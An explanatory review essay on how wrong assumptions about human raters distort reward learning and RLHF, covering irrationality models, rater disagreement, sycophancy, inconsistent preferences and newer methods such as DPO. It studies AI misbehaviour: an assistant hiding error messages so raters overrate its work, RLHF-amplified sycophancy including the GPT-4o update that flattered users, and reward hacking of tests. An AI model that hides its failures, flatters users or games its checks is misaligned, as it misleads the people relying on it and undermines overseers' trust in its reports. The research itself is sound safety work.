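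A learner with a wrong model may also need more comparisons. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that when judgements depart from the Bradley–Terry model at all, the number of comparisons needed to rank n items grows roughly as n² instead of n log n. The model lets a learner infer how A compares with C from how each compares with B, and without it every pair may need its own test. This is another worst case, because the argument allows the departures to be as unhelpful as possible.

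### Irrationality that helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They then inferred each person's reward using the correct model of that person and, separately, the usual Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model did so badly on people with systematic biases that keeping the initial guess was sometimes better than learning from them.

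With the right model of their irrationality, irrational people could reveal more about what they want than perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged if they didn't. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality improved inference at some strength. Boltzmann errors help in the same way, by making behaviour depend on the size of the gap in value between options, which perfect behaviour would hide.

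In many cases, the learner needed to know only the type of irrationality, not its strength. This suggests that a rough correction for a known bias could be better than none for comparisons too. But Chan and colleagues tested only demonstrations by simulated people, and chose the biases themselves. With real raters, someone first has to find out what the biases are.

### What raters compare

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

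The damage depends on how the two option sets differ. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the shopper would pick the same item from either set, the mistakes cancel out on average under certain symmetry conditions. The worst cases arise when the best option was not available to the person and the robot overlooks some poor options that were. The person's choice can then be the worst option the robot considers, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In simulations with demonstrations, this kind of error reduced reward by about 2.1 units on average, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds.

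Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because both options are on the screen. But the formula also assumes that raters judge the behaviour itself, and they can judge only what they notice. Raters approved of OpenAI's robot hand because it appeared to be grasping the object. Someone who skims two long answers likewise compares impressions of them. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the mistake is now in the grounding function instead of the option set.

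Even raters who see everything may not judge behaviour by its total reward. Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge by regret instead. They taught 50 people a delivery game, with rewards described as dollars, and collected 1,812 judgements of short clips. Regret predicted these judgements better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. With plenty of data, both formulas led to near-optimal policies, but with less data the regret formula did so more often. The study used one simple game whose rewards the raters already knew, so it does not show how people judge in general.

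Researchers can also change how raters judge instead of changing the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments that included training people to judge in a particular way and changing the question they were asked. Reward functions fitted with the total-reward formula worked well even on judgements from people trained to use regret, which is consistent with the earlier theoretical result.

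For chatbots, it makes little difference whether preferences are modelled by total reward or by regret. Knox and colleagues note that the two formulas give the same result when both pieces of behaviour start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance, which is true of two complete answers to the same question. Neither formula accounts for a rater who prefers an answer because it is longer.

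## Systematic errors in human ratings of language models

Raters' judgements can be systematically biased in ways other than a preference for longer answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed the problems of RLHF and divided them into tractable ones, which better raters, data or training could deal with, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They admit that the boundary is not sharp, but they class careless mistakes as tractable. The problems they class as fundamental include raters' inability to judge difficult work and the risk that a model misleads raters.

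Casper and colleagues also call fitting a reward model to human values a "doubly-misspecified problem", because one person's values are hard to represent with a reward function and a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Much of their case for the first claim comes from IRL research by Hong and colleagues, Skalse and Abate, and Armstrong and Mindermann, whose results mostly concern demonstrations.

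Disagreement among raters is a newer problem, because IRL usually studies one person at a time, while a reward model pools the judgements of many. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as noise. If 70 percent of raters want short answers and 30 percent want detailed ones, it gives short answers a reward 0.85 higher for everyone. Collecting more comparisons would not reveal the two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a proof that identifying different kinds of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

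RLHF also differs from IRL in that raters judge the model's own answers, so training rewards any answer that leads them to overrate it. Drivers whose trips end up in an IRL data set, by contrast, were not reacting to the algorithm.

An example from Casper and colleagues shows how comparisons go wrong when raters overlook something. Type A answers are worth 1, and raters always see this. Type B answers are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think they are worth 0. Raters who always pick the answer that looks better therefore choose A 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41, in A's favour, and the gap would be the same if B were worth 1,000.

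Asking for scores would help here, because B's scores would average 4 and A's would average 1, but Casper and colleagues note that scoring takes more effort. The example also depends on raters always picking the answer that looks better to them. Raters who followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would sometimes pick B even when it looked worthless, and would choose A only 44 percent of the time overall. B would then correctly rank above A, but by only 0.25 instead of the true gap of 9.

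### What raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model did. It assumes that they guess the rest and choose according to the Boltzmann formula, applied to the value they expect. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the rater.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Raters who see no error think there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant left the computer alone, which is worth 0, and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure, so they expect a value of −1.2. With β = 1, they prefer the log without an error to the one that shows the error 98 percent of the time.

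Ordinary RLHF then trains the model to do what looks good to raters. Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result. Deceptive inflation means making raters overestimate the model's work more than they otherwise would. Overjustification means sacrificing some actual performance to make good work look good, for example by filling the log with unnecessary details. They prove that if the same events always look the same to raters, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults.

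One repair is to include the rater's beliefs in the formula, as part of what Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function. If researchers know those beliefs exactly, comparisons are sometimes enough to find the best policy. In other cases, the comparisons leave the values ambiguous, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily bad. In our example, comparisons with the error-free log reveal only the average of −1.2. Values of −1.5 for an untouched computer and 0 for a hidden failure fit just as well, and they would make hiding failures look harmless. Lang and colleagues improved performance in small experiments by modelling the rater's beliefs, but researchers would first have to find out what real raters believe.

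Casper and colleagues classify limited visibility as a tractable problem. That is reasonable when developers can show raters more, as OpenAI did when it added white lines to the pictures of its robot hand, but less convincing for an assistant whose logs run to thousands of lines. Even complete information may not be enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

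### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can strengthen a bias in the ratings. Developers usually train for reward while penalising drift from the original model. In the ideal case, this changes the probability of each answer according to

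new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s·r),

where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the training, which is greater when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters prefer agreement in 73 percent of comparisons, so the reward gap is about 1. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40 percent with s = 1 and to 83 percent with s = 3. If the original model never agreed, the rate would stay at zero.

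The strength of raters' preferences matters, as well as how often they favour agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters and training changes the language model only slightly, whether it shifts toward agreement or correction depends on the average log odds of raters' preferences across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

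Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken view added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. The same selection made sycophancy less common on the other prompts.

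These figures describe reward models, which may also favour a false answer because they cannot detect that it is false. For evidence about people, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share it, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as an untested conjecture.

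In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers to their own prompts. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed.

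OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had pointed out that developers often evaluate a reward model by human approval, which is also what they trained it on, so the same errors can affect both training and evaluation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users.

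Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20 percent. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the method, but they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's belief is false. It also leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

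### Unsettled preferences

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, a chatbot dataset, and about a fifth differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

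Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 57 percent, they judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In another 32 percent, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot, based on whatever stood out at the time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. When preferences form this way, the rater may have no settled reward function to express, even imperfectly.

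In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so their inconsistency did not average out as random inconsistency would. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings count, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who gives nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Comparisons may also be more consistent than these scores, as Christiano and colleagues found for video clips. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They recommend repeating a few questions as an easy first step, to see whether people give the same answers.

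Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also bias many raters in the same direction, but they have not measured the effect.

### Beliefs about the system

People may also choose differently because they disagree about what the machine can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is a better choice than a longer, safer route for a skilled driver, but a worse one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect ratings. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

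Each group had 46 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study did not involve language models, but something similar could happen with them. For example, a rater who expects a chatbot to make arithmetic mistakes may prefer an answer that tells the user to check the sum.

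Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent never slipped, preferences from a rater who knew this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when the rater believed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, preferences from the rater who knew this again led to a higher return, −7.4 compared with −8.5. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness they tried.

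Their remedy is to show raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour before asking for judgements. This is easy to add to training because developers only have to run the current model. The examples must be representative, since a developer could influence ratings by leaving out the failures.

### Weighting comparisons by rationality

A more general repair is to count some comparisons less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own rationality parameter. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula

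β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

turns this into a value between 0 and 1. The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias it takes to lower β substantially, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. The reward model then learns almost nothing from the second comparison.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, such as sticking with a bad investment because of money already spent. They simulated ratings in which the biased answer was chosen three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained with the adjusted weights answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 42.4 percent before training. When trained with β fixed at 1, the model answered only about 1.8 percent correctly. Other fixed values did no better, because lowering β everywhere does not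 change which answer the ratings favour.

The method worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For the four on which it was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The method also needs some raters to choose correctly, because lowering β can make the reward model ignore a bad comparison but cannot make the model learn the opposite preference. With five biased choices for every correct one, the trained model's score fell to 53.5 percent.

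These questions have correct answers, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge when it consistently favoured the wrong answer. Nobody has comparable labels for how long or how warm a reply should be. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI risks paternalism when it overrides people's stated preferences, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have long studied. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and part of it is built into the judge.

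### Newer training methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the earlier training rule in reverse. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(s·r), the change in probability reveals its reward:

r = (1/s) · log(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Suppose s = 1 and training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B. The implied reward gap is log 4, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters prefer A 80 percent of the time. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the raters' comparisons.

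DPO therefore keeps the Bradley–Terry model of human judgement, and a bias in the comparisons passes directly into the language model. Raheja and Pochhi also describe Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which replaces Bradley–Terry with a model that assumes people weigh losses more heavily than gains. It learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels.

AI feedback uses a language model instead of human raters to compare answers. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach because it could avoid raters' biases. But Horter and colleagues point to evidence that language models pick up human cognitive biases from both their initial training text and later training. A judge model trained on human preferences may pass the errors in those preferences on to the new model. Someone also still has to decide whether the judge's standards are right.

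Written principles make some of those standards explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and plays "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the later stages of training aimed to align the model's behaviour with these values. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", so written principles have not replaced human choices there.

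Comparisons alone cannot establish that flattery is a mistake. Developers can state this in a written principle, but the principle still has to affect the rewards. For example, OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Checking answers automatically goes furthest in removing the human model. A program that runs tests on code does not score answers higher for being confident or flattering. But someone has to write the tests, which brings back the problem of specifying a reward by hand. A model may pass the tests without doing what their author intended, a failure known as reward hacking. Anthropic's system card has a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments. Many qualities have no such test, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that human preferences remain central to safety training and personalisation.

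Developers can combine all these sources. In 2025 OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like an answer among the things it considers when choosing rewards. OpenAI also has to decide how much weight to give each one, and its GPT-4o update went wrong when changes to the mix of rewards put too much weight on pleasing the user.
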